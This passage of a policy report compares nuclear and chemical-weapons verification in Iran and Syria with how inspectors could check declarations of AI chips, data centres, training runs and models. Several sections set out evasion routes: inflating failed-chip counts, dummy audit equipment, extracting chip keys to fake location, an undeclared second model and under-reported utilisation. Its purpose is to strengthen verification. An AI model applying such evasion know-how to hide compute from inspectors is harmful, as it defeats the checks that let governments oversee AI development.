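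The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran at the end of June 2025. They returned later that year, and Grossi told the Board that they had inspected many of the facilities the attacks had not affected (IAEA 2025). Inspectors lost most of this access again, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a new war and hit nuclear sites again. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility. That month, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

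The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* summarises the report that Grossi sent to member states on 13 November 2026. The IAEA could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or of 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The agency had lost continuity of knowledge over the highly enriched stock more than a year earlier, and could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material.

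The highly enriched stock is 60 per cent uranium-235, so it contains about 265 kilograms of the isotope, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. At 60 per cent, most of the enrichment work needed for weapon-grade uranium is already done, so even a small hidden centrifuge plant could finish it fairly quickly.

None of this is evidence that Iran has moved the material or started to build a weapon. dpa-AFX's *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) quotes Grossi telling the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no sign of repairs at the bombed sites. He added that satellite monitoring was no substitute for access.

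Iran blames the attacks for the situation, as its ambassador argued in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025). Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would not see the damaged facilities until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Iran has also accused its enemies of using the IAEA as legal cover for military strikes.

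To help find hidden material, the United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. According to The Business Times, Iran responded that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy for the United States. The offer may therefore give Iran another reason to keep inspectors out.

Even full access would not immediately resolve the accounting. If inspectors returned and found 400 of the 440.9 kilograms, the missing 41 kilograms would contain almost exactly one significant quantity. The missing material might be under rubble or have leaked from damaged cylinders, or Iran might have hidden it. Inspectors had a measured figure for this stock before the strikes, but they would now have to treat part of it like an old entry for losses to waste, which they can estimate but may never be able to check.

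### Syria's chemical weapons

The closest comparison outside the nuclear field is Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 after a nerve-agent attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. The convention requires members to declare all their chemical weapons and destroy them under observation by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

The OPCW's monthly report *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026) confirms the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities and of all the declared chemicals that Syria sent abroad in 2014. But the OPCW wrote in the same report that it still could not consider Syria's declaration "accurate and complete".

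Since 2014, OPCW inspectors had identified 26 issues, such as possible undeclared agents and munitions, and had resolved only seven. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved.

Governments disagreed about what these gaps meant. At a Security Council meeting in 2023, Russia maintained that Syria had fully met its obligations (United Nations, *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*). But Syrian forces had continued to use chemical weapons after the declared stock was gone, which was strong evidence that they had kept or made some. Inspectors would be unlikely to get similar evidence of a hidden nuclear stock, because its owner would probably never use it.

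Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened the country to inspectors. By May 2026, OPCW teams had visited more than 20 of the suspected locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. At several undeclared sites that month, they found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of documents. The news site Arab 48 (2026) reports that Syria counted 54 aerial bombs similar to those used at Latamneh in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions similar to those used at Ghouta.

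The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that Syria had since declared another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites (Al-Monitor, *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons*, 2026). She also said that the OPCW had verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. In July, the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, which it had suspended five years earlier (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026).

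UN News' *Syria* (2026) overstates the May discovery by describing it as closing a long-standing gap in Syria's accounts. In the same article, France's delegate cautions that the find only begins to reveal the extent of the hidden programme. The Syrian state agency SANA (2026) reports that in early November an OPCW team identified more equipment that had probably served to produce or use chemical weapons. At the pace of their first fourteen months, inspectors would need four to five more years to visit the remaining locations.

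Some evidence may also disappear before inspectors arrive. In the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared cylinders vanished from a site that Syria had reported to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. In October, the OPCW's new director general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that late payments by members, above all the United States, could force the organization to cut back its work in Syria, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

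The OPCW had known for twelve years that the declaration was inconsistent, much as the IAEA knew that North Korea's was. Inspectors found the bombs only after a change of government gave them access to the sites, documents and people.

### What the successes share

South Africa is the clearest success among the nuclear cases because inspectors eventually accounted for the material of an entire weapons programme. Its government had decided to give up its weapons and wanted other countries to believe that it had. Syria's new rulers also have little reason to protect their predecessor's secrets. In a smaller case, Romania's new government told the IAEA in 1992 that the old one had secretly reprocessed a small amount of plutonium in 1985.

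These checks depended on cooperation, so they are a poor test of how inspectors would do against a state determined to cheat. The governments that opened their archives had the least to hide or wanted to expose someone else's crimes. North Korea is a better test. Inspectors there detected a false declaration with a few measurements, but learned little more once the state stopped helping.

Good records mattered almost as much. In South Africa, inspectors could recalculate production day by day, but they struggled with the tails and other waste, for which the plant had kept poor accounts. Syria's new government has handed over more than 100,000 pages, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. A state that has destroyed its archive could cooperate fully and still be unable to prove that its declaration is complete.

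South Africa's programme was also very small. The National Academies suggest that it may be the smallest and shortest that produced a weapon, and expect verification to be much harder in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. A 5 per cent margin was at most one significant quantity in South Africa, but would be more than 1,100 for the American stock of HEU. The United States also has about 60,000 cylinders of tails, a hundred times as many as South Africa, and would still have warheads whose contents inspectors could not weigh.

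## Could AI chips and data centres be left out of a declaration?

Governments worried about advanced AI may one day agree to limit how they develop it, and each would want to check what the others were doing. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm that declared large-scale uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared large-scale uses. An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, and "large-scale" means thousands of chips working for several months.

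Undeclared work could take place in a data centre that inspectors know about, in one they don't, or on chips scattered among many small sites. The first case is a question about training runs and models. The other two involve hidden chips, which are the closest parallel to warheads hidden in a tunnel. Baker and colleagues describe devices that could monitor the data traffic and power use of declared chips, but not of chips left out of the declaration. To find those, inspectors would depend more on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

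Baker (2023) examined what nuclear inspectors' experience implies for AI in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems for non-proliferation, arms limits and nuclear test bans, but the IAEA's older system repeatedly missed undeclared sites. The strongest systems' record, like the American record of finding foreign weapons programmes, excludes any violation that nobody noticed.

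Baker concludes that the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed, provided governments prepare. Governments need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing models and data. Baker also wants them to set up a limited inspection system early, with legal powers they can extend later, because all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors should probably get the power to search for undeclared sites early, given the IAEA's long dispute over its right to look beyond declarations.

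### Counting from the factory

Inspectors could draw up a balance for a country's chips like the one for plutonium:

expected stock = chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips failed or retired

They would then compare the result with the chips that the country declares and shows them.

The first entry should be easier to establish for AI chips than for plutonium, because so few companies can make advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies make that memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore check one company's records against another's. If TSMC left 100,000 chips out of its accounts, the memory makers' accounts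 should still show deliveries of memory for them.

Production is large and growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes with Google, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used for comparison. The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent from the previous quarter, but their combined computing power doubled. Inspectors would therefore have to record the type of each chip as well as the number of chips, since hiding 100,000 of these TPUs would hide the equivalent of 250,000 H100s.

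Suppose a country's records imply a stock of 10 million chips, and inspectors trust this figure to within 2 per cent. That leaves 200,000 chips in doubt. As with plutonium, a state could not safely hide the whole margin, but hiding even part of it could be a serious violation. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the leading data centres in mid-2024 each had the equivalent of only 100,000 H100s.

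How much a hidden stock matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a certain number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. One sets the limit at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. An H100 can carry out up to 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic that companies often use for training. If a run achieves 40 per cent of that rate, which is an assumption, then

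time to reach the limit = limit / (number of chips × 0.4 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵)

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 months | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 15 days | 5 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 1.5 days | 15 days | 4 years |
| 200,000 | Under 2 hours | 18 hours | 73 days |

The 200,000 chips could be used to exceed any of these limits within three months. Under the strictest proposal, even 1,000 would be enough. That is 0.01 per cent of a stock of 10 million, and no balance based on estimates will be that accurate.

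Public estimates are not yet accurate to 2 per cent either. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the institute found it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a residual category called "Other". Correcting this one mistake lowered its estimate of the world's total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. Inspectors with access to factory records should do better than outsiders working from sales estimates, though the American plutonium accounts show that bookkeeping errors can go uncorrected for a long time.

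Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's figures to estimate how much computing power is unaccounted for. Of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million without a known owner, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But the cluster could be larger if a known owner took part in the violation, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is.

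A dishonest state could most easily inflate its count of failed and retired chips, just as it could overstate how much plutonium it lost to waste. If it claimed that 500,000 of its chips had failed when only 300,000 had, it could hide 200,000 working chips without leaving a gap in the balance. Inspectors could prevent this by having states keep failed chips until someone has counted them, which can't be done for plutonium that drained into the soil decades ago.

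### Chips that have already gone missing

Smuggling is the best evidence of how well anyone keeps track of chips today. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch reached this figure in two ways. The first started from the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing from legitimate trade, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. Two cases, one involving Supermicro servers and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths of that total. Epoch then allowed for allegations that might be false, chips that might not have reached China, and unreported smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000.

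Most of the uncertainty comes from the last adjustment. Suppose 150,000 of the reported chips reached China. If the known cases cover 80 per cent of all smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. If they cover 25 per cent, it is 600,000, and if they cover 10 per cent, it is 1.5 million. Epoch chose a median of about 25 per cent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be a good guide to chip smuggling.

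The other approach starts from the Chinese market, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year, then added an allowance for chips that buyers had imported without going through a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000. Epoch borrowed much of the method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock suggested a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

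Epoch compares its result with the CNAS estimate and with one by ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology:

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents smuggled | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The ranges overlap, but this only weakly confirms them, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch used part of the CNAS method. Epoch's two approaches also draw on some of the same press reports. Averaging their results narrowed Epoch's final range, perhaps by more than the evidence justifies.

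The Megaspeed case is a small example of checking chip imports against a count of chips on site. According to press reports that Epoch cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The shortfall of 50,000 is an allegation, and nobody has proved that those processors went to China. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Megaspeed says it obeys export-control law.

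Trade statistics can reveal similar gaps between countries' records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap, but so might differences in how the two countries record goods that pass through a third country.

Epoch's 660,000 is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. A balance that looks accurate for the whole world can be badly wrong for a single country, so a treaty would need figures for each country. China could declare the smuggled chips, but outsiders would have no reliable import record to check its figure against, so the uncertainty of more than a million H100-equivalents would remain.

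### Registering chips and checking where they are

Unlike plutonium, chips are separate objects that a factory can number. A registry would list each chip when it was made and record every later sale, installation and retirement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. They argue that the supply chain is narrow and that a hidden data centre may be hard to spot. Advances in distributed training also allow several data centres to work together on one model, so a violation might not need a single large site.

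A registry would let inspectors start from the factory's list instead of the state's declaration. Suppose that 200,000 of 10 million registered chips are at a hidden site. If inspectors pick 150 entries from the factory's list at random and ask to see each chip, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.98^150

or about 95 per cent. The method is much weaker against small diversions. With 2,000 hidden chips, a sample of 150 would include one only 3 per cent of the time. A missing chip may also have an innocent explanation, such as a sale that nobody recorded.

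Inspectors can't confirm that a rack contains the right chips just by looking at it. In a case described in BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, American prosecutors allege that smugglers used dummy equipment to pass audits. Chip inspectors therefore need item authentication too, though it should be easier than for warheads because a chip's appearance isn't secret and its electronics can help identify it.

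Regular visits to every site would be expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to check a chip's location remotely. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

distance to the chip ≤ 300 km × (milliseconds for the round trip) / 2

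If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 600 kilometres of the server, so it cannot be in mainland China. A slow response proves much less, because network delays can make a nearby chip seem far away.

The check works only if the answer comes from the right chip. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They expect chips would need better protection against tampering before states could rely on this method to check one another.

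In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that he and his colleagues compared methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Physical inspections and timed messages met all four criteria, while satellite positioning, video inspections, inspections by post and inventory software each failed at least one. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages did. Feldgoise cautions that timed messages still have serious limitations and says that inspections are useful for following up.

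Location checks could help verify completeness if they are combined with a registry. If the registry lists 10 million chips from the factory and 9.8 million respond, inspectors know which 200,000 to ask about. Some will be broken or switched off, or will belong to owners who keep them off the internet for security. The others may be at a hidden site. Without the registry, inspectors would not know that any chips had failed to respond.

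Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers, or an intermediary with ties to China could be using it to train models. This is a good argument against relying on location to enforce export controls, which depend on who is using the chip. It is a weaker objection to a declaration of chips, because inspectors who know where a chip is can at least ask what it is doing.

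### What the law required in late 2026

International agreements requiring countries to declare their AI chips are still proposals. The most relevant legislation is American and concerns exports. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have required advanced chips to carry a security mechanism before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion.

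A House committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether an exported chip has been diverted. The department could choose among several methods, including timed messages and "periodic" audits at the customer's site. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that a customer who knows when an audit is coming can move equipment beforehand, a worry nuclear inspectors share about stored warheads.

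The semiconductor industry's trade association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae reports that, according to Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

Political support grew in November after a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covers more than 100,000 processors. That is a small number compared with the 800,000 TPUs Broadcom shipped in a single quarter.

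In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on the final text. The Act would let the government locate chips but not switch them off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, requiring each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting.

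Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without importing any. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the Commerce Department regulate this. On 17 November the department had already announced limits on shipments to Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies had been using data centres to train models.

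Even if all these measures take effect, they will not produce a baseline declaration. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act applies to chips sent to, or transferred within, foreign countries. China would also want information about the chips inside the United States, which the Act would not provide.

### Finding data centres from outside

Inspectors can also start by looking for the buildings. A data centre has to get rid of the heat from its chips, and the equipment for this is often visible from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes looking for large fans or cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby electricity substation. Together, these features distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

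In one search, the institute learned from a newspaper that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. Researchers then found the exact site in satellite images of the county, where they noticed a large area of cleared land and buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They knew which county to search because of the newspaper report, and a government hiding a data centre would try to prevent such reports.

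When Epoch launched its survey in November 2025, it covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch puts this coverage at about 15 per cent, though 17 per cent would be closer. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the 15 per cent to a later world total of 20.2 million, but Epoch calculated it from the earlier total.

By 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated its coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The rest may not be hidden, because Epoch concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. The survey shows how much a small organisation can learn about companies that are mostly not trying to hide, so it is a poor measure of how well Epoch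 could find a secret site.

Once Epoch has found a site, it estimates the power of the computers inside from the number and size of the cooling units. At a Google data centre in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook the type of cooling equipment and got an implausible 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time, so if it estimates 100 megawatts, the true figure is probably between about 70 and 140. Satellites can help to reveal an undeclared data centre, but this margin of error is too wide for them to show whether a declared one has a few thousand more chips than its owner admits.

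The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* acknowledges that satellite images cannot show which chips a building contains. It still found the images useful for checking public claims about data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, where activity at the sites did not always match what the companies had announced. It focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings.

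Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs fade as a site shrinks:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Outward signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

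Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. The evidence for that figure comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four misses are too few to show exactly where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better. They think a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice if a state was actively hiding it, though concealing 100,000 would be difficult.

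An agreement might cover sites that are much too small for satellites to find reliably. One proposal would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. A site just over that limit would be about 600 times smaller than the smallest ones satellites can reliably find.

Electricity records can also provide leads, since data centres use a large and steady amount of power. But so do some factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which inspectors could check one by one. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other commercial buildings use about as much power as the smaller ones. Inspectors also need utility companies to cooperate, and a state that is hiding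 data centres could refuse to allow this.

### Are chips easier to account for than plutonium?

A hidden warhead uses no power in storage, but a chip must run to be useful for AI. An H100 uses about 1 kilowatt, including cooling and other equipment, so 200,000 of them would use about 200 megawatts. This is close to the heat output of the reactor that the National Academies thought satellites could detect. But the state could spread the chips over 200 sites, each with cooling equipment no more conspicuous than a hospital's. Training one model across so many sites is harder than in one building, and how much harder depends on technical progress that negotiators could not easily predict.

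In other respects, the two kinds of accounting compare as follows:

| | Plutonium and HEU | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the stock | Largely from the Cold War, with poor early records | Mostly made in the past few years |
| Producers | Each state's own plants | Mostly a few companies that supply the whole world |
| What inspectors count | Bulk material, measured with some error | Separate objects with serial numbers |
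| Amount that matters | A few kilograms | From about a hundred chips to many thousands, depending on the rules |
| Civilian owners | Few, and mostly under IAEA inspection | Many companies, with no comparable inspections |
| Useful life | Thousands of years | Years |

The biggest advantage for inspectors of AI chips could be that the stock is so new. Epoch estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that growth continued and factories registered every chip they made from today, then in two years the chips sold before registration began would make up 16 per cent (1/2.5²) of all the computing power ever sold, and in three years about 6 per cent. Waiting wouldn't help nuclear inspectors as much, because most of the material they need to account for already exists.

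Hidden chips could still be dangerous even as their share of the total shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities, so the same chips could do more each year until they wore out. The IAEA can keep its significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kilograms for decades, but an AI agreement would probably have to keep lowering its limits. With each reduction, inspectors would have to look for smaller sites among more ordinary buildings.

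Suspicions about hidden AI chips are harder to act on than suspicions about a secret reprocessing plant, which has few innocent explanations. A company might have 1,000 AI chips in an unmarked building for ordinary commercial reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, but warn that low-bandwidth training could make these cards more useful for violations.

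New factories could take away the advantage of concentrated production. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Openly operated domestic factories are a more immediate problem. China already makes some of its own AI chips, and the more it makes, the more a Chinese declaration will depend on Chinese production records. Inspectors would then be checking a state's declaration against that state's own records, much as they do at an enrichment plant.

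For now, most of the records belong to companies in other countries. At the present rate of growth, each year of delay in starting a registry would multiply the amount of untracked computing power by about 2.5.

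## Could training runs and models be left out of a declaration?

Inspectors who had counted every AI chip in a country would still not know what the chips had computed. An agreement on AI would probably require states to declare their large training runs and the resulting models. In a training run, chips process huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A finished model is easier to hide than a large training run, because its weights are a computer file that may fit on a hard drive, while the run takes thousands of chips months of work.

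### What a proof about a model can show

Cryptographers can now prove which model wrote a given reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype from the AI company Anthropic and outside partners. It works like this:

1. The company publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them.
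2. A user sends a prompt, and the model produces a reply.
3. The company computes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produce this reply from this prompt.
4. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). On one H100 chip, FlashProve handled about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 20 seconds. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, while FlashProve would process that many in about 9 seconds.

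Proofs still take a lot of chip time. FlashProve used 72 to 94 times as much as ordinary software running the same model. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at once, far fewer than in a normal conversation, and proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Companies normally use rounded decimals, whose results can change slightly with the order of the calculations.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover that can handle up to 16,384 tokens. It proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as computing them. The proofs cover a whole-number version of the model, which in one test chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions, so a company would have to serve the whole-number version for the proofs to apply. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and if the weights were secret, they would leak after about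 20,000 proofs.

Proving how a company trained a model is much harder, because each step of training also adjusts the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews systems for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. One proves single steps of a method that trains only a small set of added weights. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, each proof takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Another system, from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), takes 17 to 31 seconds per step and also ties the proof to the declared data.

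*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) quotes an earlier estimate that proofs of training a model from scratch would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training. At that rate, proving a 30-day run on the same chips would take about 41,000 years.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this burden by proving the finished model's test performance instead. The company commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't adapt the model to them. It then proves how well the committed model does on those questions. The prototype took 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers for a model with 13 billion weights. The proof doesn't show how the company trained the model or how much computing that took.

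Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would instead check a few randomly chosen steps of a run. The company would commit to its data, starting weights and procedure before the run, then publish hashes of intermediate results throughout it. When an auditor picked a step, the company would have to prove that the declared procedure produced that step's results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, not counting the proofs, and that a proof of concept is about three years away. They list thirteen unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover models like Maverick that use only some of their weights for each token, or training spread over several data centres.

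### A second model

Suppose a company trains two models and commits only to the first. It can prove that the first model produced every reply its customers receive. Those proofs would look the same if the second model did not exist, just as tests of declared warheads look the same whether or not others are hidden in a tunnel.

A regulator could narrow the gap by requiring the company to send a proof with every reply, one of the uses Anthropic suggests for FlashProve. The company then could not use an unapproved model to answer customers who checked the proofs. But its own researchers could still use that model, since they would not ask for a proof.

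Solberg points out that omissions can go undetected even in a single reply: FlashProve accepts a reply that someone has cut short, because the remaining text is a valid shorter reply. Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should have, so it rejects a shortened reply. A training programme has no natural stopping point that would let inspectors tell that a run was missing.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

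Inspectors can look for missing runs by using the number of chips in a data centre to calculate how many chip-hours were available. The operator has to explain how all of them were used. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of its work, inspectors check the entries, and the operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

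*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for the computing that a customer of a cloud company has used:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the work actually achieves. For 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 per cent utilisation for 30 days, the total is

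100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶

An error of 10 per cent in the accounts would therefore be about 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount of training above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A run of that size could disappear inside the error. Over a longer period, the accounts would have to be even more accurate:

| Error in the accounts | Operations in doubt after 30 days | After one year |
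|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 1% | 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.1% | 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Utilisation is the hardest number in the formula to check. The export paper suggests comparing the total with the chip-hours on customers' bills to reveal missing hours. But if the operator reports 40 per cent utilisation and achieves 44 per cent, the chip-hours are correct and the extra 10²⁵ operations don't appear anywhere. Inspectors therefore need to know how efficiently the declared work could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

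Chips are much easier to account for when they are switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that where monitoring leaves doubts, inspectors could have the chips turned off and check that they stay off.

### Measuring the electricity

A power meter outside the chips provides evidence that the operator's software can't alter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden computation such a meter could not rule out. Ruling it out is difficult because the energy used by one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

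Suppose an operation can legitimately use from 0.8 to 1.2 units of energy. An operator declares 100 operations, so inspectors have to accept a reading of up to 120 units. If the operator runs the declared work at 0.8 units each, it uses 80 units, and the other 40 are enough for 50 hidden operations at the same rate.

From measurements on A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues estimate the largest amount of hidden work as a share of what the machine could do at full speed. At full speed, the 100,000 chips in the example could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. If the same shares applied to them, the results would be:

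| What inspectors have | Hidden work, as a share of full capacity | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter only, upper limit | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Power meter only, amount hidden by one specific method | at least 0.41 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Power meter, rerunning of declared work and the tightest other restrictions | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

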